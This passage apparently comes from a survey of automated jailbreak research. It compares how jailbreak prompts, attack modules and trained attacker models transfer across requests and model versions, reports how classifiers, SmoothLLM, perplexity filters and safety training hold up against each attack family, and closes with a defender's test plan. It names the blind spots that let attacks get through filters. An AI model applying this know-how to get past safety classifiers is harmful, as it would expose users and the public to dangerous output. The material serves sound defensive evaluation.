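The prompts that had jailbroken Vicuna had the lowest transfer rate of the three transferred sets, but they solved the most behaviours because there were so many more of them. When a model is hard to jailbreak, the prompts that succeed against it are stronger, so they transfer at a higher rate, but the requests they succeed on are also easier. This explains how JCB's transferred prompts could reach 83.1% on Mistral-7B when attacking that model directly gave only 76.5%. The 83.1% covers only the 148 requests that Llama-2-7B had already answered.

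The same effect complicates a result in *ICON* (2026), which describes a multi-turn attack. Of the prompts that succeeded on Claude 4.5, 95.9% also worked on GPT-4o. *ICON* attributes this to a shared tendency to defer to authority, but selecting only prompts that succeeded on a strict model could produce a similar figure.

Reused prompts are still a useful first test because they require few model calls. Gohil's 148 prompts from Llama-2-7B needed fewer than six GPT-4o calls per success, while the direct attack could have used up to 24. But a tester who tried only the reused prompts would have missed most of the successful attacks JCB could achieve against GPT-4o.

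Other attacks also transfer less well to closed models. *JailBound* (2026) reports that prompts optimised on Qwen2.5-14B succeeded 41.2% of the time on Llama-3.1-8B, 36.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29.5% on GPT-4.1 and 20.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### JailbreakSkill's modules on new requests and models

Wen and colleagues avoided this selection effect by also counting prompts that failed on the original model. They tested seven modules that JailbreakSkill had written in its second stage, chosen for solving the most previously unsolved behaviours. Each module generated one prompt per request, and they sent the same prompt to the model the module came from (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4.6), to DeepSeek-V4-Pro and to GLM 5.2.

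| Requests | Original models | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GLM 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out AdvBench or HarmBench prompts | 36.2% | 40.6% | 25.6% |
| 55 prompts original to JailbreakBench | 29.1% | 35.3% | 20.3% |

The transfer ratios are 1.12 for DeepSeek and 0.71 for GLM on the held-out prompts, and 1.21 and 0.70 on the separate JailbreakBench set. Changing the test set lowered success on every model but barely changed the ratios, so the losses from new requests and from new models seem to be largely separate. DeepSeek's high ratio is unsurprising because JailbreakSkill's original modules had already solved 97.9% of AdvBench on that model within ten calls.

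Success rates varied widely between modules, which the averages don't show. On held-out prompts, one module succeeded 46.5% of the time on GPT-5.4, 77.2% on DeepSeek and 58.4% on GLM. For another, the rates were 44.4%, 22.2% and zero. Wen and colleagues tested only seven modules, all among the most productive, so a typical new module would probably transfer less well.

The success rates also miss some transfer, because a reply counted as a success only if the main judge gave it a 5. One module had a success rate of only 3.0% on GLM, but its 67 replies averaged 0.744 on the StrongREJECT scale, and the main judge gave 57 of them a 3 or 4.

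### Reusing strategies and preferences

Liu and colleagues built an AutoDAN-Turbo library of 21 strategies by attacking Llama-2-7B, then used it without updates on six other models. With Gemma-7B as the attacker model, this library averaged 48.9% over all seven targets, nearly as high as the 52.5% the same attacker averaged on them in the main tests with a library of 73 strategies. However, the comparison includes no run with an empty library, so it is unclear how much the 21 strategies contributed.

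The attacker model can matter more than new strategies. Against Gemini Pro, the same 21 strategies had a 48.0% success rate with Llama-2-7B as the attacker and 64.4% with Llama-3-70B. Letting the library grow during the new attacks usually added only about two percentage points, and Llama-2-7B found no new strategies.

The evidence for reusing a controller's preferences comes mainly from MAJIC. The preferences it had learned on Llama-3-8B were a useful starting point on GPT-4o, but most of its gain over random choices required updating them during the attack.

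### A trained attacker on held-out behaviours

*All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful* (Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues, June 2026) introduces IHO (Indirect Harmfulness Optimization), which repeatedly trains an attacker model to prefer those of its prompts that a judge scored higher. It splits the 100 JailbreakBench behaviours into 60 for training and 40 for testing, with every harm category in both groups. The table compares IHO with the untrained attack it builds on, at up to 512 calls to the target model per behaviour.

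| Target | Training behaviours: untrained | Training behaviours: IHO | Held-out behaviours: untrained | Held-out behaviours: IHO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 57% | 88% | 53% | 90% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68% | 87% | 68% | 97% |
| Llama-3-8B | 58% | 73% | 50% | 80% |

On these models, training helped at least as much on held-out behaviours as on training behaviours, which is good evidence that the attacker did more than learn individual requests. The evidence is less clear for two versions of Llama-3-8B with extra adversarial training, where the gains were 38 and 45 points on training behaviours but 22 and 30 on held-out ones. The same judge also guided the training and scored the results.

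Transfer to new models worked best when the old and new models were about equally robust. Attackers trained on weak models did poorly against strong ones, and those trained on strong models also lost effectiveness against weak ones. *MJ* (2026) reports that a multi-turn attacker trained only against gpt-oss-20b succeeded about 98% of the time against both GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Without results for an untrained attacker on the same two models, we can't tell how much the training transferred.

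### Later versions of the same model

The clearest history comes from GPT-3.5, where *Do Anything Now* (2023) tested jailbreak prompts from online communities on the March, June and November 2023 versions. Prompts from the major communities worked about equally well on the first two. On the November version, about 71% of them succeeded less than 10% of the time, including the ones that had worked best before. The new version refused these prompts even when they contained a harmless arithmetic question, so it had evidently learned to recognise the templates. Three prompts from smaller communities still succeeded more than 80% of the time.

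Repeating the search worked better than reusing old prompts. In *All in How You Ask for It*, the automated attack, which writes new prompts for each model version, kept its success rate above 80% on all three versions. Chu and colleagues later retested attacks every two weeks and found that every attack except PAIR became less successful on GPT-3.5 in mid-February 2024.

Commercial updates change many things at once, so *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026) reports a controlled test on 150 small models, trained for the study from 75 pretrained ones. Pretraining teaches a model to predict text, and post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Some of the models compared differed only in the random seed for one of these stages, while others also differed in their pretraining data. The researchers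 sent each model 3,212 jailbreak prompts, 20 times each, and counted every coherent reply that wasn't a refusal as a success.

| What differs between the two models | Correlation of success rates across prompts | Best template is the same | Reliable prompts that stay reliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-training seed | 0.984 | 67% | 75.0% |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 | 27% | 60.9% |
| Pretraining data and run | 0.779 | – | 58.7% |

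A prompt counts as reliable if it works at least nine times in ten. Some prompts near that threshold will cross it by chance, so Chang and colleagues also used half of the replies to pick the most successful tenth of prompts, then measured their success on the other half. Those prompts worked 99.4% as often on a model with a new post-training seed as on the original model, and 93.1% as often after a new pretraining run.

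Good prompts therefore mostly remain good, but their ranking is much less stable. When one template led another by 10 to 20 points, a new pretraining run reversed the order about a quarter of the time. A controller's preferences are essentially a ranking, so this makes them less reliable to reuse. Real updates probably disturb attacks more than a new post-training seed does, since developers also change the safety data. However, all of these models have at most a billion parameters, and larger ones might be more alike.

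### Do models share the same weakness?

One explanation for transfer is that different models represent text in similar ways, so a prompt that exploits a flaw in one model's representation also works on another model. *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability* (Angell, Brinkmann and He, June 2025) tested this on 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families.

Applying 33 jailbreak strategies to 313 harmful requests produced 10,329 prompts, and every model replied to each prompt ten times. A prompt's strength on the original model was the average StrongREJECT score of its ten replies. It counted as successful on another model if its highest-scoring reply there reached at least 0.5.

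To measure similarity, they gave the models 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the internal state that each prompt produced. For every prompt, they found the 100 others with the closest internal states. If G₁ and G₂ are the sets of neighbour pairs in two models, then

similarity = |G₁ ∩ G₂| / |G₁ ∪ G₂|

If every prompt shares 50 of its 100 neighbours across the two models, the similarity is 50/150, or about 0.33.

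The more similar two models were, the better a prompt's strength on one predicted its success on the other. No highly similar pair showed weak transfer, and the relationship was stronger among models with at least 14 billion parameters. But some dissimilar pairs also showed strong transfer, so similarity can't fully explain transfer.

In a second experiment, Angell and colleagues changed the similarity directly by training one model to imitate another's answers to 52,000 harmless requests. They also trained the imitating model on its own refusals so that it would keep its safeguards, and never showed it the other model's replies to harmful requests. In three such pairs, similarity rose by 0.10 to 0.14, and jailbreaks that worked on the imitating model became more likely to work on the one it imitated.

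This is stronger evidence than the correlation, but imitation may change other things besides internal similarity, such as how a model interprets instructions. Transfer also didn't consistently rise and fall with similarity during training. The researchers measured similarity at only one layer, which they chose because it best predicted transfer. For closed models, only the developers can measure similarity.

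*AnchorRep* (2026) describes a defence designed to push internal representations apart. On Mistral-7B, it cut the success rate of white-box suffixes reused on other requests from 51.3% to 1.8%. This fits the explanation, but a defence that made the model more robust in some other way could have had the same effect.

Chang and colleagues found that models with the same design, data and safety training still had partly different weaknesses. In a subset of prompts that combined 91 templates with 300 requests, they estimated and removed the effects of each template's general strength and each request's general difficulty. Sharing a pretraining run then raised the correlation between models by 0.525, compared with 0.210 before the adjustment. Models from different runs therefore seem to agree mainly on which templates are strong and which requests are hard, and much less on which particular combinations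 work. If so, templates and strategies should generally transfer better than finished prompts, which depend on one combination.

### Overlap between test sets

Overlap between the requests used to develop a module and those used to test it can make reuse on new requests look more successful than it is. Chao and colleagues took 45% of JailbreakBench's behaviours from existing collections. Suppose a module developed on those collections succeeds on 60% of familiar requests and 20% of new ones. It would score 0.45 × 60 + 0.55 × 20 = 38% on the whole of JailbreakBench, almost double its rate on new requests. Wen and colleagues avoided this by using only the 55% of behaviours that are original.

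Their held-out AdvBench prompts are a weaker test, because AdvBench contains near-duplicates, and a random split can put one among the held-out prompts and another among the rest. AutoDAN-Turbo's success rate fell by less than 4% on a separate set of requests, but that test has a similar weakness. Liu and colleagues took some of these requests from AdvBench, which was also the source of the 50 warm-up requests, so some may have appeared in both sets.

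Overlap is less of a problem when testing transfer to a new model, because the requests are supposed to stay the same. But the test can instead understate how well the attack transfers if the new model's developer has trained it on the public test set.

A held-out test can be too easy even when it contains no duplicates of the training requests. Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues put behaviours from every harm category in both the training and held-out groups, so their held-out results show success on new requests of familiar kinds. Leaving entire categories out of training would be a harder test of whether an attacker can handle new kinds of harm.

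## How defences fare against each family

A defender can learn to recognise anything an attacker reuses. A template that works on many requests, for example, gives a filter a single pattern to look for. Attacks from the families that reuse nothing show other signs that can be detected, and no defence works equally well against every family.

### What each family exposes

Linear refinement sends a series of prompts about one request, each revised from the last. Tree search revises several prompts at a time. A single prompt may look harmless, but the series rarely does. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (2026) calls high similarity among refused prompts a strong indicator of iterative jailbreaking.

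Cross-behaviour attacks do the opposite and put similar frames around different requests. The similarity is clearest in JCB and GPTFuzzer, which reuse templates. AutoDAN-Turbo reuses only strategies, so its wording varies more.

Modular attacks vary their form but depend on known parts. For example, the provider's interface for Claude Sonnet 4.6 blocked ReCode's calls much more often when they included the code template.

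Attacks in every family must draw out a harmful reply to succeed, so a check on replies doesn't depend on how the search works.

| Family | Sign it leaves | Defence that fits the sign |
|---|---|---|
| Linear refinement | successive rewrites of one request | limits and reviews at account level |
| Tree search | several related rewrites at a time | limits and reviews at account level |
| Cross-behaviour | similar frames, different requests | input classifiers and safety training |
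| Modular | changing forms, known parts | input classifiers and training on each part |
| All four | a harmful reply | output classifiers |

The main defences work as follows:

- An input classifier checks the prompt before the target answers, and an output classifier checks the reply. Llama Guard can do both, while the much smaller Prompt Guard looks only for signs of a jailbreak in the prompt.
- SmoothLLM makes several copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and follows the majority of the resulting replies. It works best against prompts that fail when a few characters change.
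- A perplexity filter uses a language model to measure how improbable a prompt's wording is, and rejects prompts above a threshold. It catches strings of near-random tokens, such as GCG's suffixes.
- Safety training on found prompts teaches the target to refuse jailbreaks that have already worked. It adds no delay when the model is in use, but the developer has to retrain the model to cover new attacks.
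- Account-level limits cap how many requests or refusals a user can accumulate. Account-level reviews examine a user's prompts together and can detect a series that looks harmless one prompt at a time.

### One defence at a time

Nafi and colleagues tested three of these defences in their LASH study of May 2026. The table shows the average ASR over six targets on JailbreakBench, scored by their language-model judge.

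| Attack | Family | No defence | SmoothLLM | Llama Guard 3 | Perplexity filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAIR | linear | 27.5% | 6.7% | 9.0% | 26.5% |
| TAP | tree | 40.7% | 24.8% | 8.2% | 40.7% |
| AutoDAN-Turbo | cross-behaviour | 34.8% | 24.3% | 18.5% | 31.0% |
| LASH | modular | 74.5% | 41.5% | 18.0% | 70.8% |

The perplexity filter barely affected PAIR and had no effect on TAP, because a language model writes their prompts, so the text looks ordinary. Chu and colleagues found the same, but in their tests the filter cut GCG's success rate from 57% to 9%.

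Llama Guard removed 80% of TAP's successes, 76% of LASH's and 67% of PAIR's, but only 47% of AutoDAN-Turbo's. Of AutoDAN-Turbo's 111 remaining successes, 80 came from two targets, Llama-3-8B and GPT-4o-mini. On the other four, its remaining success rate averaged about 8%, the same as TAP's, so the 47% figure may not contradict the idea that reuse makes an attack easy to recognise.

How well a defence works seems to depend more on what a method reuses than on whether it reuses anything. In tests on two small open models, Xu and colleagues found that Llama Guard removed 96% to 98% of GPTFuzzer's successes, but at most 31% of AutoDAN-Turbo's. Chu and colleagues found that Prompt Guard cut GPTFuzzer's success rate from 58% to 1%, but PAIR's only from 64% to 56% and TAP's from 65% to 59%. GPTFuzzer's starting templates are old and public, so classifiers have had ample opportunity to learn them.

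### Why the studies disagree about Llama Guard

*DOUBTPROBE* (Yin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested various defences on Qwen2.5-72B using 82 prompts that PAIR had found earlier. Without a defence, 45% of the prompts worked. Estimates of how well the same defence works against the same attack vary widely across this test and the other three.

| Study | Target | Share of PAIR's successes that Llama Guard removed |
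|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | Qwen2.5-72B | 81% (version 3), 51% (version 4) |
| Nafi and colleagues | six models | 67% |
| Chu and colleagues | nine models | 48% |
| Xu and colleagues | Mistral-7B | 25% |
| Xu and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 0% |

One likely reason is what the classifier checks. Xu and colleagues describe Llama Guard as a filter on prompts, while Nafi and colleagues used it to check both prompts and replies. PAIR disguises the request, so its prompts should be harder to recognise as harmful than the replies they produce.

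*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks*, from September 2026, reports results for the WildGuard classifier when it checks prompts and when it checks replies. With the prompt check, ReNeLLM still succeeded on 60% of behaviours against Vicuna-7B and 72% against GPT-3.5. With the reply check, the rates were 38% and 35%. The prompt check worked better against SequentialBreak, an attack built from fixed templates, which succeeded on 23% and 26% of behaviours with the prompt check and 65% and 60% with the reply check. Because the better check depends on the attack, a defender who can run both should do so.

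The studies also differ in how many harmless requests their defences blocked. In tests by Yin and colleagues, SmoothLLM stopped every stored PAIR prompt but refused 95% of ordinary requests, and Llama Guard 3 refused 83%. The 83% figure may reflect a problem with the setup, since Llama Guard 3 lowered a measure of answer quality by only 4.1% when it checked replies in the *CASCADE* tests. DoubtProbe, the defence that Yin and colleagues propose, let 4.9% of the PAIR prompts succeed and refused 2.2% of ordinary requests. It breaks a request into a structured outline, rebuilds the request from the outline alone and blocks the original if the rebuilt version lacks important content. A second check looks for harmful intent in the original wording.

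### Eight defences at once

Chu and colleagues tested eight defences on nine models: a perplexity filter, Prompt Guard, three versions of Llama Guard, OpenAI's moderation classifier, a safety reminder added to the prompt, and a method that deletes parts of a prompt and checks what remains. PAIR still had a success rate of 16% and TAP 19%. The success rates of GPTFuzzer and MasterKey, which both start from existing jailbreaks, fell to zero.

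These success rates of 16% to 19%, published at ACL 2025, may overstate how often truly harmful requests would get through. The nine models answered 42% of the 160 test questions without a jailbreak. In six of the 16 categories, including political activities and undisclosed use of AI, they answered at least 78%. A safety classifier with a narrower policy would rightly let many of those questions pass, and the target would then answer them. If most of PAIR's and TAP's remaining successes fall in these categories, the defences did better than the averages suggest.

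### A controlled comparison of combinations

*CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (Luo and Han) covers 19 attacks and 15 defences, and sets the same limit on target calls for all attacks in a group. Luo and Han first ran the attacks on undefended models and chose five effective ones to represent the groups. They chose ReNeLLM over TAP to represent attacks written by language models, and PAIR was not among the 19. The results on defended models are therefore little evidence of how defences fare against linear refinement or tree search.

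The table shows ASR for two of the five attacks on 100 JailbreakBench behaviours. ReNeLLM could make up to 80 calls per behaviour and SequentialBreak up to 36.

| Defence | ReNeLLM: Vicuna-7B | ReNeLLM: GPT-3.5 | SequentialBreak: Vicuna-7B | SequentialBreak: GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
| Prompt Guard | 94% | 96% | 57% | 59% |
| Llama Guard on replies | 39% | 41% | 97% | 97% |
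| Llama Guard and WildGuard on replies | 11% | 9% | 56% | 55% |
| Two classifiers on prompts, two on replies | 4% | 4% | 20% | 16% |
| Two on prompts, a safety reminder, three on replies | 5% | 7% | 5% | 6% |

Prompt Guard had no effect on ReNeLLM and Llama Guard had almost none on SequentialBreak, but combinations that included both defences worked well against these attacks. The largest combination in the table reduced successful jailbreaks by 97.4%, averaged over all five attacks. It added about two seconds to each reply and lowered answer quality by 9.2%.

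The same combination also worked on two newer models with HarmBench requests, few of which overlap with JailbreakBench. It removed 100% of successful attacks on GPT-5.4-mini and 96.3% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. These averages weight all five attacks equally, though one had succeeded on only 2% of requests against the undefended GPT-5.4-mini. The combination refused about 8% of harmless requests chosen to resemble harmful ones, none of which the models had refused without it.

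### Safety training

The undefended tests in the same study give the clearest sign that safety training works against familiar framings. Three well-known persona prompts, which tell the model to play an unrestricted character, succeeded on 0% or 1% of behaviours against GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Sending the bare request five times worked on 7% and 5% respectively, so adding the persona made refusal more likely. Luo and Han attribute this to training against fixed personas. TAP, which writes new prompts for each request, did much better on both models, though with many more calls.

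Xu and colleagues tested CircuitBreaker, a defence that fine-tunes the target model. Across Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, it removed 87% to 97% of GPTFuzzer's successes and 83% to 90% of AutoDAN-Turbo's, but only 47% to 76% of PAIR's and 61% to 69% of ReNeLLM's. This fits the expectation that training works best against attacks that reuse material. But these studies did not test this directly by training a model on prompts from one family and evaluating it on the others.

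### Judging related prompts together

PAIR and TAP send a series of similar prompts, a pattern that a classifier cannot detect if it checks one prompt at a time. *Clustering-Based Stateful Defences Won't Prevent Iterative Jailbreaking* (Sabolić, Basani and colleagues, 2026) tests a defence that looks for this pattern. The defence groups prompts by meaning. Once a group is large enough, a second classifier checks a sample and classifies the whole group as an attack or not. If it is an attack, the defence blocks every later prompt that falls into the group.

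On 35 HarmBench behaviours, this defence cut PAIR's success rate from 80% to 9%. Both figures count prompts that the defence let through, whether or not a target model would have answered them, so they aren't comparable with the success rates above. The defence also stopped Best-of-N, unsurprisingly, because all of that attack's prompts are variations on one request. The researchers did not test a cross-behaviour or modular attack. They also found that attackers can adapt to this kind of defence, so a determined attacker may exceed 9%.

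Harmless users also send similar prompts, so similarity alone is a poor reason to block someone. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) raises the same problem for defences of other classifiers, since a series of stills from a security camera might look like an attack. The second classifier is meant to prevent such mistakes, but if it wrongly flags a group, everyone who asks about that subject is affected.

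### Do tests on fixed prompts overstate robustness?

Yin and colleagues tested defences by replaying stored prompts. Nafi and colleagues probably did something similar with the perplexity filter, because TAP's success rate was identical with and without it on all six targets, which would be unlikely if they had rerun the search. In practice, an attacker whose prompt is blocked can try another, so a defence that stops all 82 stored prompts might still fail against a new one.

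The results from Sabolić and colleagues support this objection. Their 80% baseline is for a classifier based on GPT-5.6 Luna that reads each prompt separately. PAIR had up to 9,600 attempts per behaviour, and its only feedback was whether each prompt had been blocked. Testing with a short list of stored prompts would have given little idea of how often such a long search succeeds.

A defence can be worthwhile without stopping every attack, if it makes each success take enough effort. *CASCADE* reports the average success rate of a single ReNeLLM run, which takes at most 20 target calls, and the share of behaviours on which at least one of four runs succeeded. The last column below divides 20 by the single-run success rate to give a rough estimate of the target calls needed per success.

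| Defence on Vicuna-7B | One run | Four runs | Target calls per successful run, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 91% | 33 |
| Prompt Guard and WildGuard on prompts | 16.5% | 43% | 121 |
| Llama Guard and WildGuard on replies | 3.8% | 11% | 533 |

With the pair of output classifiers, a success took about 16 times as many calls, and one could estimate the increase in computation in a similar way. The table also supports the objection, because repeated runs helped more against defences. Four runs instead of one raised the success rate by half without a defence, but almost tripled it with either pair of classifiers.

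A 16-fold increase in calls may not be enough, because tokens are cheap. It matters most where the provider limits calls or reviews accounts after repeated refusals. It should also matter more for linear and tree searches, which must repeat the search for every behaviour, than for an attack that can reuse one good template across hundreds of requests.

### What a test plan should include

A defender should test the whole system, with its filters switched on, against at least one search from each family. The cross-behaviour family needs two, one that reuses templates and one that reuses strategies, because defences affect them very differently. As a control, the defender should also resend a plain request as many times as the attacks are allowed to call the target. In *CASCADE*, 80 plain attempts succeeded on 98% of behaviours against the undefended Vicuna-7B, while TAP reached 75% with the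 same limit. Without the control, the defender might credit TAP with successes that required no jailbreak.

*A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) recommends keeping known jailbreaks in a regression suite, a fixed set of tests to repeat after every change to the system. These tests can show that an old weakness has returned, but passing them doesn't show that new jailbreaks would fail.

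The plan should report ASR@B at several limits, such as 1, 10 and 100 calls, with and without the defence. Running four attacks on 100 behaviours, with up to 100 calls each, takes at most 80,000 target calls across both conditions. If an attack succeeds on none of the 100 behaviours, its true success rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 3%, at the 95% confidence level.

Evaluators should exclude some behaviours, and ideally whole categories of harm, from both the attacks' warm-up and the tuning of the defence. Otherwise, a filter may look stronger than it is because the developer set its threshold on the test data.

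The judge that scores the results should not be used in the search, and should check that the reply fulfils the original request. The plan should count prompts that pass the filter separately from jailbreaks, because a prompt can pass the filter without producing a jailbreak. People should also check a sample of the judge's verdicts on the defended system's replies, because its accuracy can differ between defended and undefended systems. In Luo and Han's check, the HarmBench classifier agreed with human labels on 82% of replies from undefended models and 90% from defended ones.

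Testers should also send the same system harmless requests, both ordinary and borderline, since a filter that refuses everything would pass all the other tests. With a commercial model, they should record the state of the account. Luo and Han note that providers may apply stricter filters to accounts with repeated violations, so an attack run late in the test may face a stronger defence than one run first.
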